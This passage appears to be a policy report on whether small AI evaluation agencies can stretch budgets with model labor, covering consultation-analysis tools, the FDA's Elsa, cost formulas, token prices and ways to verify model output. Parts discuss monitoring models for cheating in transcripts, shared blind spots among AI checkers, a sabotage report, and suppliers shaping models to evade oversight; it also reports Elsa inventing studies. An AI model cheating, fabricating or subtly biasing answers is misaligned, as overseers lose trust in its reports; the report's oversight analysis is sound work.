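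Other tests measured accuracy in more detail. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tried the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a much larger trial, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses about disability benefits and employment support. The Department for Transport built a separate tool, CAT, and assessed it in *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). All three evaluations used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a tool assigns a theme that people reject or misses one that they would assign.

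| Test | Tool compared with people | People compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Consult on cosmetic procedures, with reviewers editing its answers | 0.76 | – |
| Consult on the water industry, against two expert groups | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult on disability benefits, with reviewers editing its answers | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| CAT on test questions, against people who had not seen its answers | 0.75 | – |
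| CAT on live consultations, with reviewers editing its answers | 0.93 | – |

CAT scored much higher when reviewers started from its answers. The two tests used different questions, which may explain some of the gap, but people also tend to accept a plausible answer when they see one. The lower score is probably the better guide to how well CAT works by itself. That score is still respectable, since trained people often disagree about what a response means.

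The benefits trial has a related problem. Each reviewer started with Consult's answer and changed it. If two reviewers make different changes, each ends up closer to Consult than to the other, even if every change is correct. Consult's higher score therefore doesn't show that it was more accurate than a person. An agency that wants to know how many errors its models make should have some staff do the work without seeing the models' answers first.

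Consult was weakest at identifying responses that didn't fit the list of themes. In the Scottish test, reviewers marked 793 responses as containing some other theme, while Consult marked only 47. Some of the reviewers' marks were mistakes, and the reviewers later realized that Consult's original, longer list had included most of the missing themes. But Consult itself rarely flagged that themes were missing. An evaluator who gave a model a list of known ways to cheat could miss a new one for the same reason.

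Deciding on the themes also took the most effort. The Scottish officials took a median of 23 seconds to check the themes assigned to a response, but they went through several demanding rounds to agree on the list of themes. Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process would not be sustainable for future consultations. The Department for Transport now recommends that staff concentrate on the list and treat checking individual responses as optional. In tests without human help, CAT had found 124 of the 165 themes that people identified.

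### How much time the tools saved

The transport ministry estimates that CAT saves 50 to 70 percent of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, which it defines as about 15,000 responses. Across four projects, it puts the savings at around £500,000 and 15,000 hours. These figures assume that people would otherwise have analyzed every response carefully, but officials sometimes read only a sample in very large consultations. In those cases, the ministry got a fuller analysis but saved less than the estimate implies.

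The larger figures are forecasts. The UK government hopes Consult will eventually save 75,000 days of manual work a year, worth £20 million in staff costs. To come close to that, departments would have to stop checking every response. The Scottish officials wanted to do this but did not yet feel confident about it.

General-purpose assistants seem to save much less. A government trial of Microsoft Copilot, which helps with everyday office work, found that it could save each official about two weeks a year. That is roughly 4 percent of their working time, equivalent to four more people at an agency with 100 staff. This would help, but it would hardly change how the agency compares with a frontier developer. The big savings came from a narrow, repetitive task, using a tool that a specialist team had built for it and tested against human work.

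### The FDA's assistant

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new drugs and medical devices, introduced its AI assistant, Elsa, in June 2025, while it was losing staff. BioCentury's *FDA hit by massive cuts* (2025) put the layoffs announced that March at roughly 18 percent of the workforce. According to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026), the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some in May. Elsa could summarize reports of side effects, compare drug labels, help review plans for clinical trials and suggest which sites to inspect first.

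When the FDA launched its AI tool Elsa, it announced that it was already using the tool to speed up reviews of trial plans. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that some of the employees interviewed found Elsa accurate and helpful, while others had seen it give wrong answers. Three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One of them said that anything they didn't have time to double-check was unreliable.

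These interviews can't establish an error rate, and they cover an early version of Elsa. The FDA has since replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. In May 2026 it released Elsa 4.0, which can search data from more than 40 previously separate systems. A reviewer can now find in one query what once took several. But Athni warns that a mistake in such a search could spread through the rest of a review, and that another sudden round of layoffs could leave too few people to catch it.

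Despite its staffing losses, the FDA met nearly all of the deadlines it had agreed with the industry for the 53 novel drugs it approved in 2025, according to an Endpoints News analysis summarized in The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. Elsa may have helped, but nobody has separated its effect from that of people working harder or putting other tasks aside. The analysis also covers only approved drugs, so it leaves out any applications that were still waiting.

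Work without a public deadline seems to have suffered. In BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025), eight leaders of companies and institutions with drugs in trials described slower contact with the FDA and worse guidance for early and mid-stage research. Smaller companies were affected most. Most of the sources were anonymous and had an interest in faster service, but their complaints are compatible with the FDA's good record on deadlines, since an agency under pressure will probably protect the work that outsiders measure.

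The FDA is now trying to hire again. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in November that the agency was still short of staff after the previous year's departures. It wants to hire reviewers, inspectors and criminal investigators, among others, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA says it's hiring more than 1,000 new staffers*. The agency evidently doesn't regard Elsa as a replacement for the people who left.

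Elsa has also lost some of its champions. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that the commissioner who launched it, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left. The acting commissioner still called AI a top priority, but a former official said it was unclear who was in charge of the agency-wide effort. CAISSI, which has had no permanent director since July, could easily have the same problem with an ambitious AI program.

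### Adding analysis and cutting staff

UK AISI and the consultation teams kept their staff when they added models. If the models had found nothing on UK AISI's platform, the institute would have lost two weeks and £1,000 but kept all its other defenses. The consultation teams could compare the tools with people because they still had people who knew how to do the work. They found that the tools sorted responses nearly as well as human reviewers, and they also found where the tools fell short.

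If an agency cuts staff before adopting models and the models disappoint, the work goes undone or the remaining staff rush it, and fewer people have the time or knowledge to notice errors. The FDA laid off employees two months before it introduced Elsa, so experience with the tool could not have shown that the agency could spare them. The decline in the agency's guidance is evidence about the loss of staff, not about Elsa, because the decline might have been worse without the tool.

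The Trump administration has linked AI to job cuts more openly elsewhere, through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort that began in 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes this link as explicit and suggests that it may make officials more reluctant to adopt tools that could free them for better work. It is hard to tell what happened to quality, because agencies' public inventories of AI uses do not cover DOGE's projects. Even for listed uses, the safeguards are often unclear. In 2025, more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about risk management.

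An evaluation agency with a few dozen staff has few jobs to cut, so the more likely danger is that a legislature will treat cheap models as a reason not to add staff. The consultation results somewhat support a smaller budget for sorting and labeling, but they don't support having fewer people who can decide what to look for. At UK AISI, code review took more of the best engineers' time because the model gave them more to judge.

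### What small agencies can expect

AI adoption has sped up across the US government, but mostly in large agencies. Brookings found that the number of reported uses rose by 69 percent between 2024 and 2025, to five times the 2023 total. Five large agencies accounted for more than half of the uses. The 11 agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees that reported any uses had 60 combined, or 2 percent of the total.

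These counts exaggerate how far behind small agencies are. The average large agency reported 211 uses and the average small one five, but Brookings counts an agency as large only if it has more than 15,000 employees. Large agencies therefore averaged at most about 14 uses per 1,000 employees, while an agency of 300 people with five uses would have about 17. Agencies also reported the counts themselves, and a chatbot for staff counts the same as a system that helps decide medical claims. Where agencies gave a project's stage, nearly 60 percent of uses were still pilots or had not yet started operating.

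Whether a tool will serve fifty people or fifty thousand, someone at the agency has to get it through procurement and security rules, learn its weaknesses and update it when the model changes. Most agencies get outside help, and contractors built or helped build 72 percent of the systems in use whose origins agencies described. A small agency that depends on a contractor still needs someone who can tell whether the product works, but the federal government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025.

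Budgeting is also slow, since federal agencies start preparing a budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. At the pace METR currently estimates, models' time horizons would double five times in that period, so an agency would have to guess the abilities and prices of the models it was requesting money for. If the guess is wrong, a small agency has few other programs it can move money from.

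CAISSI and UK AISI are better placed than most bodies of their size, because testing models is their job and many of their staff are engineers. UK AISI ran its automated attacks with its Inspect framework. CAISSI also uses Inspect, so it could repeat much of the exercise without designing the software from scratch. It would still need its department's approval to buy access to the models, and engineers with time to review the results.

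Agencies without many engineers can borrow tools. The Independent Water Commission used Consult without building it, and the government's Incubator for AI has published the code. Borrowing also keeps a small agency from paying to build something that companies will soon sell. The Incubator had also built a general assistant called Redbox, which 5,330 officials used at its peak, but stopped developing it once technology companies offered secure tools that did similar work. An evaluation agency would probably do best to buy a general assistant and have its engineers build the tests that nobody else will.

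## How much extra work a small budget could buy

Model labor costs much less per hour than staff, but an agency also has to pay people to direct the models and check their work. How much extra work its budget can buy, the subject of premise 4, therefore depends on the price of model labor and two other quantities. These are the share of staff hours that models can replace, *s*, and the staff time spent directing and checking the models for each hour they replace, *c*.

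Take a piece of analysis that used to need 100 staff hours. If models can replace 80 of them, people still do the other 20 by hand. At a checking cost of 0.1, they also spend 8 hours on the models' work. The job now takes 28 staff hours, so the same people can do about 3.6 times as much. In general, the staff multiplier is

*M* = 1/((1 − *s*) + *s* × *c*)

This has the same form as Amdahl's law, although *s* is now a share of staff hours and not of elapsed time.

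*M* depends heavily on how long checking takes. If *c* rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in the example, *M* falls from 3.6 to 2.3. If *c* stays at 0.1 and models can replace 95 percent of the hours, *M* rises to about 6.9, but the staff then spend two-thirds of their time checking.

If checking took no time, *M* could be at most 1/(1 − *s*), which is 5 when *s* is 0.8 and 20 when *s* is 0.95. Checking time also limits *M* to 1/*c*, even if models do everything else. For example, an agency whose staff spend six minutes checking each hour of work they hand to models can do at most ten times its old work.

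### Ten million dollars and an $84 million job

The Institute for Progress (IFP) published a cost model for the American center in 2026. It starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies by 1.8 to get an all-in cost of about $350,000 a year per employee. Adding 10 percent for overhead brings this to $385,000. IFP then adds 10 percent of that $385,000 for contracting and 8 percent for computing, for a total of about $454,000.

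At these ratios, the center's annual appropriation of $10 million buys about 22 staff, $0.85 million of contracts and $0.68 million of computing. IFP estimates that the center's full set of tasks would cost up to $84 million. The 22 staff would need a multiplier of 8.4 to do all of them on $10 million.

If checking took no time, models would have to replace at least 88 percent of staff hours to reach the multiplier. If each hour replaced required 0.1 hours of checking, they would have to replace about 98 percent. Above 0.12 hours of checking, or about seven minutes, the agency could not reach the multiplier even if models replaced every staff hour.

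The table compares this with larger budgets and a more limited program. The $15 million budget includes the center's share of its technology loan, and $20 million is the amount in Representative Obernolte's bill. The limited program is IFP's $26 million version, which would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards but leave out many secondary tasks.

| Budget and job | *M* needed | *s* if checking is free | *s* if *c* = 0.1 | *s* if *c* = 0.3 |
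|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, full program | 8.4 | 0.88 | 0.98 | Impossible |
| $15 million, full program | 5.6 | 0.82 | 0.91 | Impossible |
| $20 million, full program | 4.2 | 0.76 | 0.85 | Impossible |
| $10 million, limited program | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

Nobody has measured *s* for an evaluation agency, but 0.98 is not believable today. A value that high would leave people one hour in fifty for everything models can't do, including choosing threats, arguing with companies and designing evaluations, for which METR found no model's work good enough to use. The 0.68 needed for the limited program is much more plausible, because programming and reading transcripts take up much of an evaluator's time.

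A larger budget can make up for less automation. Doubling the appropriation to $20 million lowers the share of the work that must be automated from 98 to 85 percent. Those last 13 points are likely to be the hardest to automate, so Congress could probably double the appropriation before developers could build models that do that work.

### What the calculation leaves out

IFP assumes that every employee costs the same, which it says overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior technical staff. An agency that relied on models would need mostly senior people to check them, so $10 million might pay for fewer than 22 employees. Of 22 employees, two or three would be support staff if the agency kept IFP's ratio of one for every six to ten technical employees.

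The formula treats all staff hours as interchangeable and assumes that checked model work is as good as the staff's own. It also ignores waiting time, which extra labor can't shorten.

IFP expects building evaluations to take up most of the center's early technical work. An agency could manage with a smaller multiplier at first if it borrowed tests from UK AISI or built its own over several years, so leaving out these options makes the task look harder than it is.

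The most serious omission is computing, because the calculation assumes it shrinks with staff hours. IFP's $84 million program includes about $5.7 million of computing, which the center would still need if models did most of the staff's work. Paying for it out of a $10 million budget would leave enough for about ten people, with contracts kept at 10 percent. They would need a multiplier of about 18. Even if models could replace every staff hour, ten people could supervise them only if checking each replaced hour took at most a little over three minutes.

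### The price of model labor

Developers charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's price list for GPT-6.2 Astra give the same rates for the companies' flagship models: $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Rereading text the model has recently processed is far cheaper, at $0.20 per million tokens for Fable 5.2 and $0.40 for Astra. This discount matters a great deal for agents, which reread their own history at every step of a long task.

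An agent's run of 50 million tokens would cost about $42 on Fable 5.2 and $51 on Astra if 96 percent of the tokens were reread text, 3 percent were new text and 1 percent were the agent's own output. These figures exclude charges for storing the text. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes tests run with the security company Irregular, reports that runs limited to 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The average is probably low because many runs ended well before the limit.

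An employee costs about $214 an hour on IFP's figures, assuming 1,800 working hours a year. Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a METR chart to estimate what AI models cost for work that would take a person an hour. At their cheapest, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs rose steeply on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, reaching $350 an hour for OpenAI's o3.

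Ord sees moderate evidence that the hourly cost is rising exponentially as models take on longer tasks. If so, the headline time horizons would overstate the length of tasks an agency could afford to run. But METR's prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates, and Ord thinks the true prices could be several times lower. All the models in the chart are also more than a year old.

A more recent example is less discouraging. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break into UK AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones", and no model the institute tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a 50-million-token run costs $50 and one run in ten succeeds, each success costs an average of $500, or $25 per hour of expert time.

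These prices are low next to a salary, but an agency trying to multiply its output would buy many hours. With *s* at 0.8 and *c* at 0.1, 22 staff would do the work of 79 people, and the models would do about 113,000 staff hours of that work a year. If the agency spent its entire $0.68 million computing budget on them, it could pay $6 for each of those hours. With a multiplier of 8.4, it could pay only about $2. Anthropic's automated research experiment cost $22 per hour of agent work, including training, although an agent may do more than an hour of human work in that time.

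Prices are falling. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, and its successor costs 20 percent less. OpenAI takes 40 percent off eligible background requests that can wait up to eight hours, which would suit an agency reading transcripts overnight. But both companies add 10 percent for some services a government is likely to want, OpenAI for versions that meet federal cloud security rules and Anthropic for processing that stays in the United States.

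An agency may also have to pay more in the fields it most needs to test. OpenAI's specialized hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, costs two and a half times as much as Astra. Anthropic's safeguards automatically send many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models unless the customer has passed a verification program. An unverified agency could therefore pay for Fable 5.2 and have a weaker model do much of the work.

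### Why a proper test costs more

Some testing is cheap. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight public benchmarks at roughly $800. The 22-person agency could pay for about 850 such rounds a year, far more than it would need.

Testing agents with a small token budget can underestimate what they can do. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated time horizon at the frontier on narrow cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. These horizons use an 80 percent success rate, stricter than METR's usual 50 percent. An agency that could afford only the smaller limit would report a horizon about one-seventh as long.

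In UK AISI's tests with Irregular, each doubling of the token allowance raised the success rate by about the same amount, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens helped only about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million. Evaluators still can't simply skip the larger runs, because about 8 percent of the institute's tasks were solved only with more than 10 million tokens.

UK AISI and Irregular suggest choosing the allowance with the lowest average cost per success. That is sensible for finding out whether an attack is cheap enough to be common, but it may underestimate the danger from a hostile government, which could accept a much higher cost.

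Newer models also make better use of a large token allowance. For models released over the past year, the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used allowances of 5 million to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the typical benchmark default. METR (2026) quotes their finding that newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks more reliably rather than by using fewer tokens. Falling prices make it cheaper to repeat an old test, but an agency has to test the newest models, which can keep making progress for longer.

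The benefit of extra computing depends on the subject. On a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual allowance. AISI finds that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. A small budget would therefore probably be enough to test chatbots' medical advice thoroughly, but not to study cyberattacks as thoroughly.

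One of UK AISI's analyses used 78 cyber tasks. As a rough estimate, ten attempts at each would take 780 runs and cost $39,000 at $50 a run. The small agency could afford about 17 such tests a year if it bought nothing else, which is enough to cover the main releases.

The budget is too small for longer tasks. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour, and billions for work that takes a week. With the same mix of tokens as before, a billion tokens would cost between $830 and $1,020. Testing one model once, with 780 attempts at a billion tokens each, would cost $650,000 to $800,000, roughly the agency's whole computing budget for the year.

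UK AISI is working on ways to predict the result of an expensive run from cheaper ones. An agency with a small budget would gain the most from this, but it would have to trust the prediction because it couldn't afford the expensive run needed to check it.

Some evaluations have costs besides tokens. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that a customer had asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, one that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments help bid up the price. At those prices, the small agency's computing budget would buy between six and thirteen flaws.

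Axios also found that outside testers often share a single connection to an unreleased model, with a cap on usage. Such a cap could keep an agency from running a large test before the release, even if it had the money.

### Exchanging five posts for computing

An agency could respond by employing fewer people and buying more computing. If the 22-person agency left five posts empty, it would have 17 staff and save $1.9 million in pay and overhead. Spending the savings on computing would raise its computing budget from $0.68 million to $2.6 million, almost four times as much.

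Whether the exchange makes sense depends on the price of model labor. At $22 for each hour replaced, the original agency could buy only about 31,000 hours. Its 22 people would do the work of about 37, with no money left for running tests. If the agency left five posts empty, the remaining 17 people could hand over the full 80 percent of their work for $1.9 million. They would do the work of 61 people and still have the original $0.68 million for tests. On these assumptions, leaving the posts empty would increase the agency's output by more than 60 percent.

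The result changes if model labor costs $3 an hour. The 22 staff could then already afford all the help they could use and would do the work of 79 people, leaving $0.34 million for tests. Cutting five posts would reduce the analysis to the work of 61 people but raise the money for tests nearly sevenfold, to $2.3 million. An agency might still choose the cut if its main problem was tests too small to show what a model could do.

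METR offers a way to decide how to split a budget between agents and staff. On most tasks today, agents do better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones, because agents' results level off sooner. An agency should spend on agents until another dollar would buy more if spent on staff. METR adds that the comparison should include every cost, such as the computing an experiment uses, and not just the price of the agent. An agency would need to make the comparison on its own work, since the budget at which people overtake agents varies by task.

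An agency can take this only so far. A staff of 17 would need a multiplier of almost 11 to complete IFP's full program, but the multiplier cannot exceed 10 if checking work takes a tenth as much labor as doing it. Staff positions are also harder to restore than computing, because hiring and security clearances take so long.

### When developers use models too

All these calculations compare an agency's output with its own earlier output. Developers use models too, and if both become more productive by the same factor, the ratio of their output does not change. Suppose a developer has 300 people on safety work and an agency has 22, a ratio of about 14 to 1. If both become about 3.6 times as productive, the developer does the work of about 1,070 people and the agency does the work of 79. The ratio is still about 14 to 1, but the gap has grown from 278 people's work to nearly 1,000.

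The developer could easily gain more, since it uses its own models before anyone else can. If its multiplier were 6.9 while the agency's was 3.6, the ratio would nearly double, to 26 to 1. Delay alone could cause much of that difference. At METR's current estimate of the doubling time, an agency that takes six months to buy a new model is using models with a time horizon about one-third as long as that of the developer's models.

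This objection would be decisive if an agency had to do as much analysis as a developer. But the agency may only need to do enough to judge a certain number of claims, regardless of how many people the developer employs to produce them. IFP's program is an estimate of such a fixed requirement, because it prices a list of tasks rather than a share of the industry's effort. Whatever happens to the ratio between the agency's analysis and the developer's, a multiplier of 3.6 raises the share of that program that twenty-two people can do from about 12 percent to about 43 percent.

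But the requirement may grow. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The paper describes three ways automating the research could raise the need. AI systems doing the research may make more errors than people do. They can also produce more experiments, code and decisions for someone to review. And if progress speeds up, each decision may matter more, because each new model could be a larger advance than new models are today.

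Chan and colleagues also see ways that automation could help overseers. AI systems that do research leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not tolerate. Better models may also make fewer mistakes. But the paper is mostly about oversight of the research process, which an outside agency sees only in part, so an agency may get the extra work without the detailed logs. Chan and colleagues do not predict which effects will be larger, and they propose measurements because there is so little evidence.

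The rate of growth matters more than the size of a single gain. If the amount of analysis an agency needs doubles every year, a one-time multiplier of 3.6 will keep up for about 22 months. After that, the agency needs better models, cheaper checking or more staff to keep up. Better models are likely, but they help only if they raise *s* or lower *c*, and raising *s* adds less as *M* approaches 1/*c*.

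Economists' work on bottlenecks gives some reason to expect slower growth. When production needs two inputs that can't easily replace each other, adding more of one soon stops helping because the other limits output. A developer whose AI researchers propose ten times as many experiments may have enough computing power to run only twice as many. The results an agency has to examine would then grow much more slowly than the developer's supply of labor. Chan and colleagues cite several studies of this kind of computing bottleneck but still expect at least some acceleration.

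The same reasoning applies to the agency, whose computing budget is much smaller. The outcome depends on which side reaches its limit first, and an agency can't tell that from published information. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting by AI companies. Two of the measurements they suggest would help here, namely how a company divides its computing among uses and how much of its research spending goes to capital such as computing instead of people. With a few years of these figures, an agency could estimate how fast its own workload was likely to grow before asking a legislature for money.

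## Whether a small staff can direct and trust the work

The budget calculations include the hours staff spend checking models' work, but they assume the staff can tell good work from bad. Premise 5 depends on that assumption. Someone has to choose the question, notice a wrong answer and defend the finding to a company that disputes it. If only experts can do those jobs, model labor complements expertise, and developers will gain far more from it than a small agency will.

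### Whether novices or experts gain more

Who gains more from AI seems to depend on the task. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper about AI study materials, reviews earlier research and finds that less skilled people gained most when the AI supplied expertise they lacked or did the task reliably well. Inexperienced online sales agents, for example, gained nearly six times as much as experienced ones. Results were worse when users had to decide which AI output to accept. On a task beyond the model's ability, consultants who used AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

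Research on hacking fits this pattern. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, commissioned by UK AISI, that gave AI tools to half of its 157 participants. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the gains were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder challenges.

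By April 2026 the user's expertise hardly mattered on those challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave them to Anthropic's coding agent with prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. But these were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a successful attacker obtains a hidden piece of text, so anyone could see whether the agent had succeeded.

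Novices can also make a model's results worse. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On such questions, a non-expert reviewer may remove as many right answers as wrong ones.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) has much more data on ordinary work, covering about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by evidence, such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users with intermediate or greater expertise. Expertise meant knowledge of the task, and people outside software jobs did nearly as well as those in them. However, Claude judged both the user's expertise and the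 outcome from the same transcript, so some users may have looked more expert because their sessions went well.

If that pattern is real, it helps small agencies, because most of the gain came from moving from novice to intermediate expertise. An agency would need people with a working knowledge of each field it covers, but not leading specialists. A developer's hundreds of experts would still get more work out of models in total, though probably not much more per person.

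An evaluator's work often looks more like the task in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026). Twenty professionals at a large technology company used the same AI agent and had half an hour to build a model predicting which employees would leave. The data did not record who had left, so the agent usually invented a measure of leaving from some of the variables and then predicted it from the same variables. This made the model's apparent accuracy of about 90 percent meaningless. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

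Ma and colleagues tested how well people understood what they had built. Experts scored 51 percent on average, and novices scored 22 percent. Two experts noticed that their model was circular, but no novice did. But three of the eight experts scored zero, and the experts who understood least had left nearly everything to the agent.

Understanding also took time. Participants with high understanding scores finished only 30 percent of the task on average, compared with 76 percent for the others. Ma and colleagues treat their small study as a source of hypotheses, but this hypothesis matters for the budget calculations. An agency that pushes its experts to approve more model work per hour may lower its calculated checking cost but lose the benefit of having experts.

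A small agency that brings in generalists to clear a backlog could end up accepting AI work that hasn't been fully checked. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 code changes that AI agents had written and software projects had accepted. Less central contributors tended to accept changes even when verification was incomplete, while core developers reviewed the work more closely and suggested alternatives.

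### When checking is cheaper than doing

Some results need little expertise to check. A program can verify a formal proof, although a person still has to check that the theorem as stated is the one they meant to prove. A working exploit shows that a security flaw is real, and someone else can confirm a crash by rerunning the test that caused it.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran early experiments in which AI models read code and reported suspected flaws, but these produced too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a newer system in which the model has to write a test that triggers the bug. The system discards any suspected bug it can't reproduce. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had found this way, 180 of them in one of the two most serious categories.

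Even good reports can overwhelm a small team. The founder of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, writes in *The pressure* and earlier posts that fewer than one in twenty security reports to the project in 2025 were real, and that debunking AI-written ones wasted the team's time. In 2026 the reports became much better but arrived at twice the previous year's rate. The founder now spends almost every day verifying claims, judging their importance, writing fixes and explaining them to the public. Mozilla could call on more than 100 people to contribute code to its effort, far more than curl or CAISSI has.

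When a search reportedly finds no danger, a reviewer has no finding to reproduce. To check the claim, the reviewer has to find out which attacks the model tried, how much computing power it had, and whether it would have detected a successful attack. That can take nearly as much work as the search itself. The claim may also change during the review. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and promised another review if changes to the public version affected its opinions.

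Logs can make a failed search more informative. When Mozilla read its logs, it saw models repeatedly trying one known way of escaping Firefox's protections. They failed because Mozilla had already changed the browser's design to block it. The attempts were serious and the cause of failure was clear, so this is good evidence that the defense works against that route, but it is little evidence about routes the models never tried.

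### Known answers, blind review and second opinions

A small agency can estimate how often its models are wrong without redoing all their work. In the simplest method, staff collect transcripts in which they have already confirmed cheating, or write some themselves, mix them into an ordinary batch, and count how many the model finds. If the model finds 18 of 20, its estimated success rate is 90 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent.

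The test cases have to stay private, or later models may learn them in training. They also cover only the kinds of problem that staff thought to include. The same method can also test people. Ma and colleagues had participants review a flawed plan and a flawed analysis without AI help, and recorded which errors each person caught. An agency could use a similar exercise to decide who should review what.

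Blind double review can find problems that nobody planted. Two people examine the same sample without seeing the model's answers or each other's, then settle their differences. Ma and colleagues used this method to classify how their participants worked. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the two reviewers' agreement was 0.84 for describing workflows but only 0.65 for judging how much of the work a participant had delegated. An agency should also measure how well its reviewers agree, because where they differ, a model can't be expected to match them both.

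Suppose a model checks 5,000 transcripts for cheating, flags 200 and clears the other 4,800. Staff draw a random sample from each group, 400 transcripts in total, then shuffle them together and remove the model's labels. Two people separately read each one, and a third settles any disagreement.

| | Flagged by the model | Cleared by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 200 | 4,800 |
| Read by staff | 100 | 300 |
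| Cheating confirmed in the sample | 90 | 3 |
| Estimated cheating in the whole group | 180 | 48 |

On these numbers, the model caught about 180 of 228 cases, or 79 percent. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on three transcripts. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of cheating among the cleared transcripts is 0.2 to 2.9 percent, so the model may have missed as few as 10 cases or as many as 139. Even if the figure of 180 is exactly right, the model caught between 56 and 95 percent of the cheating.

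If each transcript takes 15 minutes, the two readers need 200 hours, while one person reading all 5,000 would need 1,250. Checking therefore takes 0.16 hours for each hour of human reading it replaces, which is already above the 0.12 at which IFP's full program became impossible on $10 million. Large batches need much less checking per transcript, since the precision of the estimated rate depends mainly on how many transcripts people read. For 50,000 transcripts, the same sample would lower the ratio to 0.016. But the agency would need a new sample whenever it changed the reading model or tested a model that cheated in new ways.

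An agency can also give the same work to models from different suppliers and have staff examine the cases where the models disagree. UK AISI did something similar when it searched its own platform. It found that different models had different strengths, and it sometimes used a second model to filter the first one's reports before engineers looked at them.

Using a second AI model to check the first is less reliable than it looks, because models can make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each miss 10 percent of the flaws in a set of risk reports. If their misses were independent, only 1 percent of the flaws would escape both. But if half of each model's misses are flaws that every current model overlooks, a little over 5 percent will escape both, and adding a third model will hardly reduce that.

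Ma and colleagues found a shared error of this kind. An Anthropic model had helped build the circular analyses, and an OpenAI model graded the notebooks first. Human experts corrected 15 of the OpenAI model's 160 scores, mostly on the item about circularity, which the model sometimes missed. Developers train their models on much of the same public text and with similar methods, so the models very likely miss some of the same errors. Disagreement between models is a good reason to review a case, but staff who skip every case where the models agree could miss the errors they share.

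### Buying analysis from the companies under review

The best models come from the companies the agency is supposed to check. If an agency used Claude through Anthropic's service to study the company's risk report, its questions would pass through Anthropic's servers and could reveal what the agency suspected. A contract can forbid Anthropic from looking at the questions, but the agency would have trouble confirming that the company complied.

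The supplier also controls access and could raise its prices, withdraw a model or change one during an investigation. Ordinary safeguards can obstruct the work even when the supplier means no harm. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a query, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups.

In the worst case, the company that supplies a model could shape its answers. Vaintrob, writing about government as a whole, says suppliers could use their position to evade oversight and influence policy, and officials might unknowingly rely on models whose behavior someone had shaped "in subtle, hard-to-catch ways". Vaintrob thinks the danger is greater if a few companies dominate the market and government lacks experienced staff who can compare products or run its own systems. By that reasoning, the agencies with the fewest experienced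 staff, which most need AI labor, are also the easiest to mislead.

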